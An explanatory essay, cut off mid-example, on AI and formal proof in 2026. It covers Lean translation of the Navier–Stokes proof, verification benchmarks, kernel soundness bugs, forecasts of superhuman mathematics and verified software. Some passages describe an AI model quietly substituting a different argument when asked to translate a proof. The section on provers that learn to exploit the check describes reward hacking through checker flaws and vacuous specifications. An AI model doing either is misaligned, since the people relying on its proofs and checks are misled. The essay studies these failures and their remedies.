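An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can keep the theorem but replace the argument. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with both a written proof and a Lean version. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed on October 6 that this is reasonable for the theorem but not for the written proof.

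In one simple example, researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which showed that the claim was true, although the proof the model had been asked to translate was wrong.

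They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code, both by hand and with GPT-6 Astra. One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation:

```
paper:   ‖N⁻¹F‖_m  ≤  C · ‖F‖_(m+4)
Lean:    ‖N⁻¹F‖_m  ≤  K · ‖F‖_(m+5)
```

F is a smooth function of two periodic variables with average zero. N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, so N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in that direction is F. The expression ‖F‖_m is the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of five extra derivatives of F, while the paper's version needs four. The two proofs get their bounds by summing different infinite series.

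The other, more substantial mismatch is in a step that helps show that two solutions are the same. The paper and the code use different formulas to bound the effect of pressure, and different arguments to reach them. The code's formula contains an extra quantity, so the paper's bound does not follow directly from it.

Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about that. The mismatches are unlikely to invalidate the result, because the Lean proof is complete without the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians have to referee the one in the paper in the usual way. The lack of a machine check on that proof matters because people will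 read the paper, not the code, to learn the method. Kevin Buzzard complained at the Royal Society in October that AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, a task they show to be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution, then makes a trivial remark about that number. If no such n exists, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage, but no program can always tell whether one exists. Lean will accept a careless translation anyway, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The result concerns the worst case, so an AI could still translate ordinary papers well, and human translators cannot settle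 every such case either.

### How well AI translates, and how well it proves

Evidence on ordinary texts is limited. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AIs did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and said he could not find a single accurate one. These users commented on individual books and did not audit all 26, but their comments suggest that AI reviewers can miss very large errors.

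*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a later project by Meta researchers and others, avoids this problem by having people write the statements. It uses 341 theorems, mostly beyond what Mathlib covers, from 24 advanced sources. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each statement and its definitions in Lean. A second expert reviewed them, and so did the research team, with help from AI models. The AI being tested gets the fixed statement and the textbook proof, and has to supply the Lean proof and any lemmas and further definitions it needs.

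A tool called Comparator then checks that the AI has proved exactly the original statement, without altering its definitions or using forbidden axioms. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, rechecks each successful proof.

With a limit of $200 per task, GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks (82%). The other eight models together solved 216. Sixty-six tasks were solved only by Astra, and 59 were solved by no model. In 73% of its solutions, Astra added its own definitions, but these could not change the theorem's meaning because the statement and the definitions it uses were frozen.

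AutoformBench measures how well AI can prove statements that people have already translated into Lean. It doesn't measure whether AI could do the translation, or whether the Lean proof follows the textbook's argument. The high scores are good evidence that proving is becoming easy, so getting the statements right is a larger share of the remaining problem.

### Verified code that proves little

For software, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a "verified" label can hide. They used Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, in which programmers write postconditions after the word `ensures`. They distinguish three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail:

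- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts the proof, but no postcondition refers to the separate specification.
- The proof does refer to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

An incorrect program can satisfy a weak specification. For example, suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] satisfies this specification.

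They first rebuilt a published method for generating verified Python code, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, and generated ten programs for each problem. They counted how many of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that named part of a separate specification:

| Python benchmark | Programs accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a named specification |
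|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, about 93% of the programs passed the basic tests, but for nearly all of them Dafny had proved only properties such as termination and the absence of certain errors, not that the program did what it was meant to do. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because its example prompt contains no postcondition and the model copied that pattern. The last column also understates how many programs had a useful postcondition, because a postcondition can be meaningful without naming a separate specification.

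The team's own system, which produces Rust code, requires every component to refer to a specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the conversion to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures. All the results come from a single model family. Still, these rates show that a count of accepted proofs is a poor measure of how much correct software an AI can write.

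### Bugs in the checker and hidden axioms

A soundness bug is a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative project in Lean, defines it as a bug that someone can use to obtain a kernel-certified proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so one such bug is enough to prove anything.

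According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel with faster arithmetic and new ways to handle complex data types, and these features introduced bugs. Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, the developers fixed five flaws that allowed a proof of `False`, all found with the help of AI. The table follows the release notes of Lean (2026) and de Moura's account of the second flaw.

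| Fixed | Flaw | Would another check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Malicious code running alongside the kernel could trick it | Yes, Comparator |
| July 28 | The kernel skipped part of some nested data types | Comparator no, current Nanoda yes, Lean4Lean no |
| August 21 | Stored answers made equality checks depend on the order of earlier ones | Yes, Nanoda |
| August 21 | The kernel failed to reject certain malformed terms | Nanoda no, Lean4Lean probably |
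| August 21 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, any kernel not built on that runtime |

The flaw fixed on July 28 became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, that both Lean and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the disproof used two unrelated bugs. It contained an invalid expression in a place the official kernel never inspected, and the old Nanoda wrongly accepted that expression. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

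OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported the three August flaws after testing the kernel with internal models. According to Lean's notes, all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but hardly affect those who check their own ordinary code. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too.

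A proof checker can also accept a false proof without any kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug in a function that splits text.

Axioms are a simpler way to prove something false, because Lean allows users to add their own:

```lean
axiom magic : ∀ a b : Nat, a = b

theorem one_is_two : 1 = 2 := magic 1 2

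#print axioms one_is_two
```

The kernel correctly accepts this theorem, because 1 = 2 does follow from `magic`. The last line performs an axiom audit, which lists every axiom the proof depends on, including `magic` here. Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. The audit also flags a proof that still contains `sorry`. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that a checker for untrusted proofs should not rely on this command, because it is part of the user interface and may have bugs. He recommended that the checker trace the axioms itself and compare the theorem with a trusted reference copy. Comparator now does essentially this.

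### Provers that learn to exploit the check

Even without an attacker, training can lead a prover to construct inputs that exploit a flaw. If the prover finds the flaw by chance more often than it finds a valid proof, most of the attempts that earn a reward are false, and it learns to use the flaw.

A model rewarded for accepted proofs can exploit a loose specification just as well as a kernel bug. It would earn the full reward for `badSort`, for example. If the same model writes both the specification and the program, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write a specification that almost any program meets.

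It is unclear how often provers learn such tricks in training. NanoProof's search produced 12 false proofs that a faulty interface accepted, and no one had asked for them. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that strong models can find much subtler flaws, at least when people are looking for them. Modern provers also get many chances to find one by accident. In Arnal and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 tasks when it could run Lean and revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer once without tools.

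### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable protection against a wrong statement is to have a person write or review it before proof search begins, and to stop the prover from changing it. This takes expert time. Fermat's Last Theorem could be stated in a single line because it uses only whole numbers and powers, which Mathlib already defines. More advanced theorems depend on definitions that someone also has to check, and AutoformBench required at least two experts per task. The specification of a large program can be long, and the program's future users may disagree about what to include.

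Software can do part of this review. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* presents programs that flag suspicious patterns, such as a division where Lean cannot prove that the divisor is nonzero. These programs take little compute and give the same result every time, but they raise false alarms and cannot check whether a statement matches what its writer meant. The paper also uses language models, which can assess meaning, but people still have to check their output.

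Specifications can be tested much like programs. One method turns the postcondition into a runnable check, which should accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. The method needs good test cases and misses any mistake they don't cover. Vempaty and colleagues applied it and related checks to 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and hidden tests, and only 535 passed every check. Their own check, that a postcondition refers to the specification, takes under ten milliseconds, but a specification that is always true can pass it.

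A stronger test is to have two people formalise the same requirement separately and then prove that the two versions are equivalent. This roughly doubles the writing work, requires an extra proof, and misses any mistake that both people make.

Running several kernels takes little computing compared with finding a proof. Keeping them independent and up to date is harder. Lean4Lean shared the July 28 flaw because its treatment of the relevant data types was adapted from the official kernel. Lean runs a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* mentions two further options: keeping the kernel small enough for people to check, which means giving up some features and speed, or proving the kernel correct. Carneiro has begun such a proof for Lean4Lean. A proof of this kind takes a lot of expert work, and some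 other checker still has to verify it.

Developers have to build the same precautions into the training loop. They can keep the prover away from the reference statement, recheck accepted proofs with a separate kernel before rewarding them, and have the specifications written independently of the prover. Each precaution slows training or reduces the supply of practice problems.

There is no easy way yet to confirm that a written proof matches its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues describe their comparison of just two passages as delicate and very time-consuming. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that translation too.

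## Whether mathematical ability has arrived before general ability

Like Marblestone, Jacob Hilton, who does theoretical research on AI alignment, expects AI to advance faster where a computer can check the work. Hilton bases a forecast on this in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, which appears to date from 2025, since it extrapolates eight years ahead to 2033. Hilton thinks it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI will be "vastly superhuman" in mathematics and other formal domains but worse than people at most white-collar jobs, with the world economy still growing by less than 10% a year.

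Hilton deliberately ignores the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which could bring superhuman ability in many fields at about the same time. The forecast also leaves out a major catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown, either of which could prevent both superhuman mathematics and broad automation.

### Hilton's premises

To count as "vastly superhuman" under this definition, an AI has to produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any mathematical problem that a person could settle with an informal argument in about ten years, so a single spectacular proof would not be enough.

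Hilton starts from the premise that mathematical work is easy to check. Board games and video games can also be scored automatically, and researchers reached superhuman play in them with relatively little effort. Hilton considers other obstacles, such as a shortage of practice problems at the right level, easier to overcome than a lack of feedback.

Recent progress supports the same conclusion. Within four years, AI went from struggling with grade-school mathematics to earning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, at times improving faster than almost any forecaster had expected. Hilton attributes much of this progress to training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

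Beyond human level, people can no longer supply solutions for a model to learn from. Hilton thinks that, with enough computing, a model could get past this point given two other things: a way to automatically generate problems that cover the mathematics people care about and get harder in small steps, and reliable translation from ordinary mathematics into a formal language. A model could learn to fool its grader if its work weren't formally checked, and it would have little guidance on which problems are interesting without informal mathematics. AlphaProof's 80 million machine-translated statements are an early version of both the problem generation and the translation, and Hilton judged that the language models of the time were not far from providing them.

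Other work should advance more slowly because success is harder to check. Hilton's example is running a small business, where AI had made unimpressive progress compared with mathematics. For jobs like this, developers may have to collect feedback that is expensive and takes months to arrive. Building the infrastructure to collect it could put such work two to five years or more behind mathematics. Hilton also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01% of world GDP. If it grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach only about 1% by 2033.

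### Does progress depend on formal proofs?

A commenter on the essay doubts that translation into a formal language is necessary, and guesses that the 2025 Olympiad gold medals came from models that had learned to check informal proofs reliably, which is mostly how human mathematicians have improved. OpenAI's approach to the test fits this view. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, without tools, and that former medallists graded its answers.

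If the commenter is right, the forecast gap could be much smaller. Lean provides a training signal only for claims that someone can state formally. A model that can judge an argument in prose might also be able to judge software or a small experiment, so developers could train it on those too.

A reply, apparently by Hilton, accepts that formal proofs did not drive the 2025 results. But it suggests that training still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which nobody has for problems humans can't solve. It also points out that AI is less robust than people by default and already better at using formal proof systems than most mathematicians, so using these systems would come naturally to it.

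Another commenter questions the decision to ignore AI's effect on AI research. An AI that was superhuman at every task whose results are easy to check could do much of the coding in an AI lab. The commenter thinks fully automating research engineering might triple the speed of AI progress, which could make the period of lopsided ability short. The commenter still agrees that such a period is plausible.

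### Tests on research-level problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose answers a program can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43. The test checks only the final answer, so a model can pass with a faulty argument.

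First Proof tests whether AI can write the arguments themselves. Eleven mathematicians chose ten lemmas from papers they had written but not yet released, and gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026).

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, AI systems at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems. The best public models had proved only two in the team's own tests, and outsiders who linked several models together added one more.

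Experts had to read these proofs to judge them, which was hard work. The models also produced thousands of pages of wrong proofs, some with the crucial mistake hidden in a tedious calculation. Google said no human had intervened in its agent's work, but the organisers could not confirm this. For the second round, they required companies to let them prompt the models directly.

### Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which it chose in 2000. One of them is the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced on September 8 that such a singularity can form. In its solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up.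 This proves one of the official statements of the problem, which allows such a force.

OpenAI's staff did a lot to organise the search. They began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each open problem, and also tried easier questions. About 100 agents worked for roughly 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no external force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

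A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

People disagree about how much the agents relied on other people's mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had already used AI to show that the Euler equations can break down under an external force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to the version with a force after hearing of their progress. The magazine also found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but concedes that de-identified data from the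 pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models.

Lean has checked the theorem, though parts of the written proof differ from the Lean version. Mathematicians said in November that the proof appeared correct but that nobody had fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the harder case, in which nothing pushes the fluid from outside. Five days later, the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

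### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Its agents used the same unreleased model as for Navier–Stokes, but a far simpler method. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy.

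Humans contributed more to a few results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. People also edited the zeta paper to make it readable. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros where the real part of its input is above 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that it has none where the real part is above 7/8, a weaker result that mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

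Machine checking covers less than half of the release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, about a third of the total. By November 29, the share was about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Problems soon emerged in the unchecked part. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument that the other two relied on, and it revised fourteen more. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three had no Lean proofs. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems.

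Human review has only begun. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

These results come closer to Hilton's definition than Navier–Stokes does, because the model worked on thousands of problems for a few hours each. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families amount to roughly 9%. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. The model might already meet the definition if each of those problems would have taken mathematicians a century, but it falls well short if a specialist could have solved many of them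 in five years. The model might also have solved more with further attempts, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge played a larger part in the Riemann proof than OpenAI's staff did in most of the October results. He worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, starting on October 6. He began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers.

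Alpöge says that he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how long the series had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also reports that he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude supplied. An expert therefore chose the direction, but Claude did essential work that he could not check by reading it.

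The machine checks were unusually thorough. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one reviewer compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers, Nanoda and con-leche, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and just over three minutes, respectively. Lean4Lean also accepted it after the reviewer raised a computing limit for five files.

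Bugs in Lean's kernel had allowed false proofs only months earlier, so con-leche's design matters. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

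The joint certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities covers the statement and proof of the original hypothesis, though nobody yet fully understands the argument. Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which concerns a wider family of functions, and the reviewer also checked statements related to it.

The Clay Institute had not decided by December 2 whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from a "pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge has not published a conventional paper, so he could not receive the prize before the end of 2028. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. In early December, people had still not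 verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

The Riemann proof also surprised forecasters. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A scenario published in February 2025, which one of Hilton's commenters quotes, was much more accurate. In it, AI solves a Millennium problem almost entirely by itself at around this time, with little immediate effect outside mathematics.

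It is harder to say whether people could have produced the proof within ten years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, people did not need AI to settle the question, although Claude and Alpöge took only six weeks.

AI's mathematical ability still has gaps. On November 19, a day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the race to find elliptic curves of high rank as an example of AI's current limits. A curve's rank is a measure of how many rational solutions its equation has.

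### Progress outside mathematics

For the forecast to hold, AI also has to remain worse than people at most white-collar work. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can measure reliably. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, where Hilton expected progress to be nearly as fast as in mathematics.

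Evidence on how well AI can do AI research is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents could evidently build and run experiments, but had more trouble with the judgement that research requires.

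Businesses are adopting AI quickly but report limited gains. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that see any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

Revenue is growing much faster than in Hilton's extrapolation. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. If both figures are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue equals about 0.1% of world GDP, a level that Hilton's calculation reaches only in 2029. Some of this revenue comes from coding, so it doesn't show that AI has caught up in fields where success is hard to check, but it suggests that the lag could be shorter than Hilton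 expected.

These measures fit the forecast of uneven skills, but they probably exaggerate the gap. The mathematical record consists of the best results from thousands of attempts. The failures can be discarded, but a company that uses AI for its accounts has to deal with the errors. Slow adoption can also reflect old software, regulation or cautious managers rather than weak models. None of these measures directly compares AI with people across most white-collar jobs.

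### Uneven skills in general models

The leading mathematical results of late 2026 came from general models. OpenAI used an internal successor to GPT-6 Astra for the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts, and Astra wrote the Lean version of that proof. Alpöge used Claude. AlphaProof and other specialised provers helped establish the field, but no system confined to mathematics has produced comparable results.

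OpenAI's results also fit the commenter's doubts about formal proofs. Its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before Astra formalised it, and more than half of the October results still had no Lean proof in late November. So these models can find new proofs without checking every step in Lean. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed enough about its training to show whether formal proofs provided much of the reward. If the models learned to judge informal arguments, their developers may be able to use similar methods for other work that is fairly easy to check.

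Understanding AI gives two interpretations of the Riemann result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, regards it as the warning sign that people had said in advance would indicate dangerously advanced AI. The other possibility is that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The proof is compatible with both, because it doesn't show how much of Claude's ability is specific to mathematics.

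Mathematics has therefore moved ahead as one skill of general models, which is what Hilton's forecast requires, rather than as a separate technology. If a specialised prover had reached this level by itself, people could have used it to verify software or settle questions in physics while other AI remained weak. Instead, the companies with the strongest mathematical AI have models that can also write software, search for security flaws and run for days in large groups. Anyone who wants only the mathematics has to restrict such a model or use a weaker one.

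## Proving software and hardware correct

Verifying software is the most direct practical use for an AI that can prove theorems. A proof covers every input, not just the tested ones, so it can rule out a whole class of faults, such as crashes or access to another program's memory. Until recently, such proofs took so much expert time that engineers reserved them for a few critical components. How much AI can change this depends on which parts of the work took the most time.

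### Two systems that people verified by hand

An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, runs with full access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) present what they believe was the first complete correctness proof of a general-purpose kernel, carried out in the proof assistant Isabelle.

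The seL4 specification describes the effect of every request a program can make to seL4, and the theorem is that the C code behaves only as the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request.

The team proved this in two steps, using an intermediate version of the kernel that has the data structures of the C code but is easier to reason about. The proof needed more than 150 invariants, which are properties that every operation of the kernel must preserve. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Establishing the invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from the specification to the intermediate version.

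A processor doesn't run C code, however. It runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it, and a faulty compiler can make a proof about the C code worthless. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presents CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, with a machine-checked proof of roughly this theorem:

```
If    CompCert turns the source program S into the machine code C,
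and   S behaves as B, without any undefined operation,
then  C behaves as B.
```

Here B covers all of the program's input and output, and whether it stops. CompCert may fail to compile a program, but it never silently produces wrong code.

One stage of CompCert decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. Leroy found the method for this hard to prove correct, so he left it unverified. He wrote a small program to check each of its answers and proved that program correct. Similarly, Lean's kernel checks each proof an AI prover produces, so the prover itself doesn't need to be verified.

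| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries | about 32,000 lines of Coq |
| Effort | 2.2 person-years for design and code, about 20 for the proof | about 3 person-years in total |

The proof of the seL4 kernel covers 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification then uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes, but often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, because the first 16 defects turned up in ordinary use, not a systematic search.

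A page on the seL4 project's website quotes a team that spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with randomly generated C programs. As of early 2011, the version then in development was the only compiler the team had tested that they could not find producing incorrect code.

### From a requirement to a repaired proof

AI-assisted verification starts with a requirement in ordinary language, such as "add up the whole numbers from 0 to n". Somebody has to turn this into a specification, and then the AI writes the code and whatever the verifier needs to prove that the code meets the specification. This Dafny example closely follows one by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*:

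```dafny
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == (n + 1) * n / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant s == (k + 1) * k / 2
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
  {
    k := k + 1;
    s := s + k;
  }
  assert k == n;
}
```

The lines with `requires` and `ensures` are the precondition and the postcondition. The verifier can't just run the loop, because n can be any size. It relies on loop invariants, which are claims that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny checks them at three points:

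- **Before the loop.** Both k and s are 0, and 0 = 1 · 0 / 2.
- **During a pass.** Suppose s = (k + 1)k/2 and k < n. The pass increases k by one and adds the new value to s, which becomes (k + 1)k/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 2)(k + 1)/2. This is the same claim for the new k, which is still at most n.
- **After the loop.** The loop stops only when k is at least n. By the invariant 0 ≤ k ≤ n, k is also at most n, so k = n, and the formula for s becomes the postcondition.

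The loop must also end, which it does because n − k shrinks with every pass and can't fall below zero.

Suppose the AI forgets the invariant `0 <= k <= n`. The program is still correct, but Dafny can establish only that k is at least n after the loop, so it reports that it can't prove `k == n`. The AI fixes this by adding the missing line. Suppose instead that the AI swaps the two lines inside the loop, so the program adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Dafny then reports that it can't prove that the formula for s still holds after a pass, and the AI has to change the code. In both cases Dafny reports only a claim it couldn't prove, so the AI has to work out whether the program or only the proof is wrong.

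Breen and colleagues automate this loop in their system AxDafny. A language model writes a complete file, and fixed checks make sure the model hasn't removed parts of the specification or told Dafny to skip a proof. Dafny then tries to verify the file. The model gets the errors and notes on its earlier attempts, and can try up to 20 times.

Larger programs need more preparation. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a ten-step process in which Claude starts from a published algorithm. A person reviews the specification, and the software then locks it. Before attempting a proof, Claude tests its proposed invariants on random inputs, because a false invariant can't be proved. It also moves difficult facts into lemmas, so that Dafny can prove each fact once and reuse it.

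### Automatic solvers and written proofs

Dafny verifies `Sum` without anyone having to write out the algebra. It turns each claim into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that automatically proves many formulas about numbers, lists and similar data. Verus does the same for Rust, a language many companies already use. People or AI still have to supply the invariants, and sometimes lemmas or assertions such as `k == n` to guide the solver.

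In Lean, the proof itself usually has to be written out, though tactics can automate parts of it. Here is the same sum as a recursive function:

```lean
import Mathlib

def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

theorem sumTo_eq (n : Nat) : 2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
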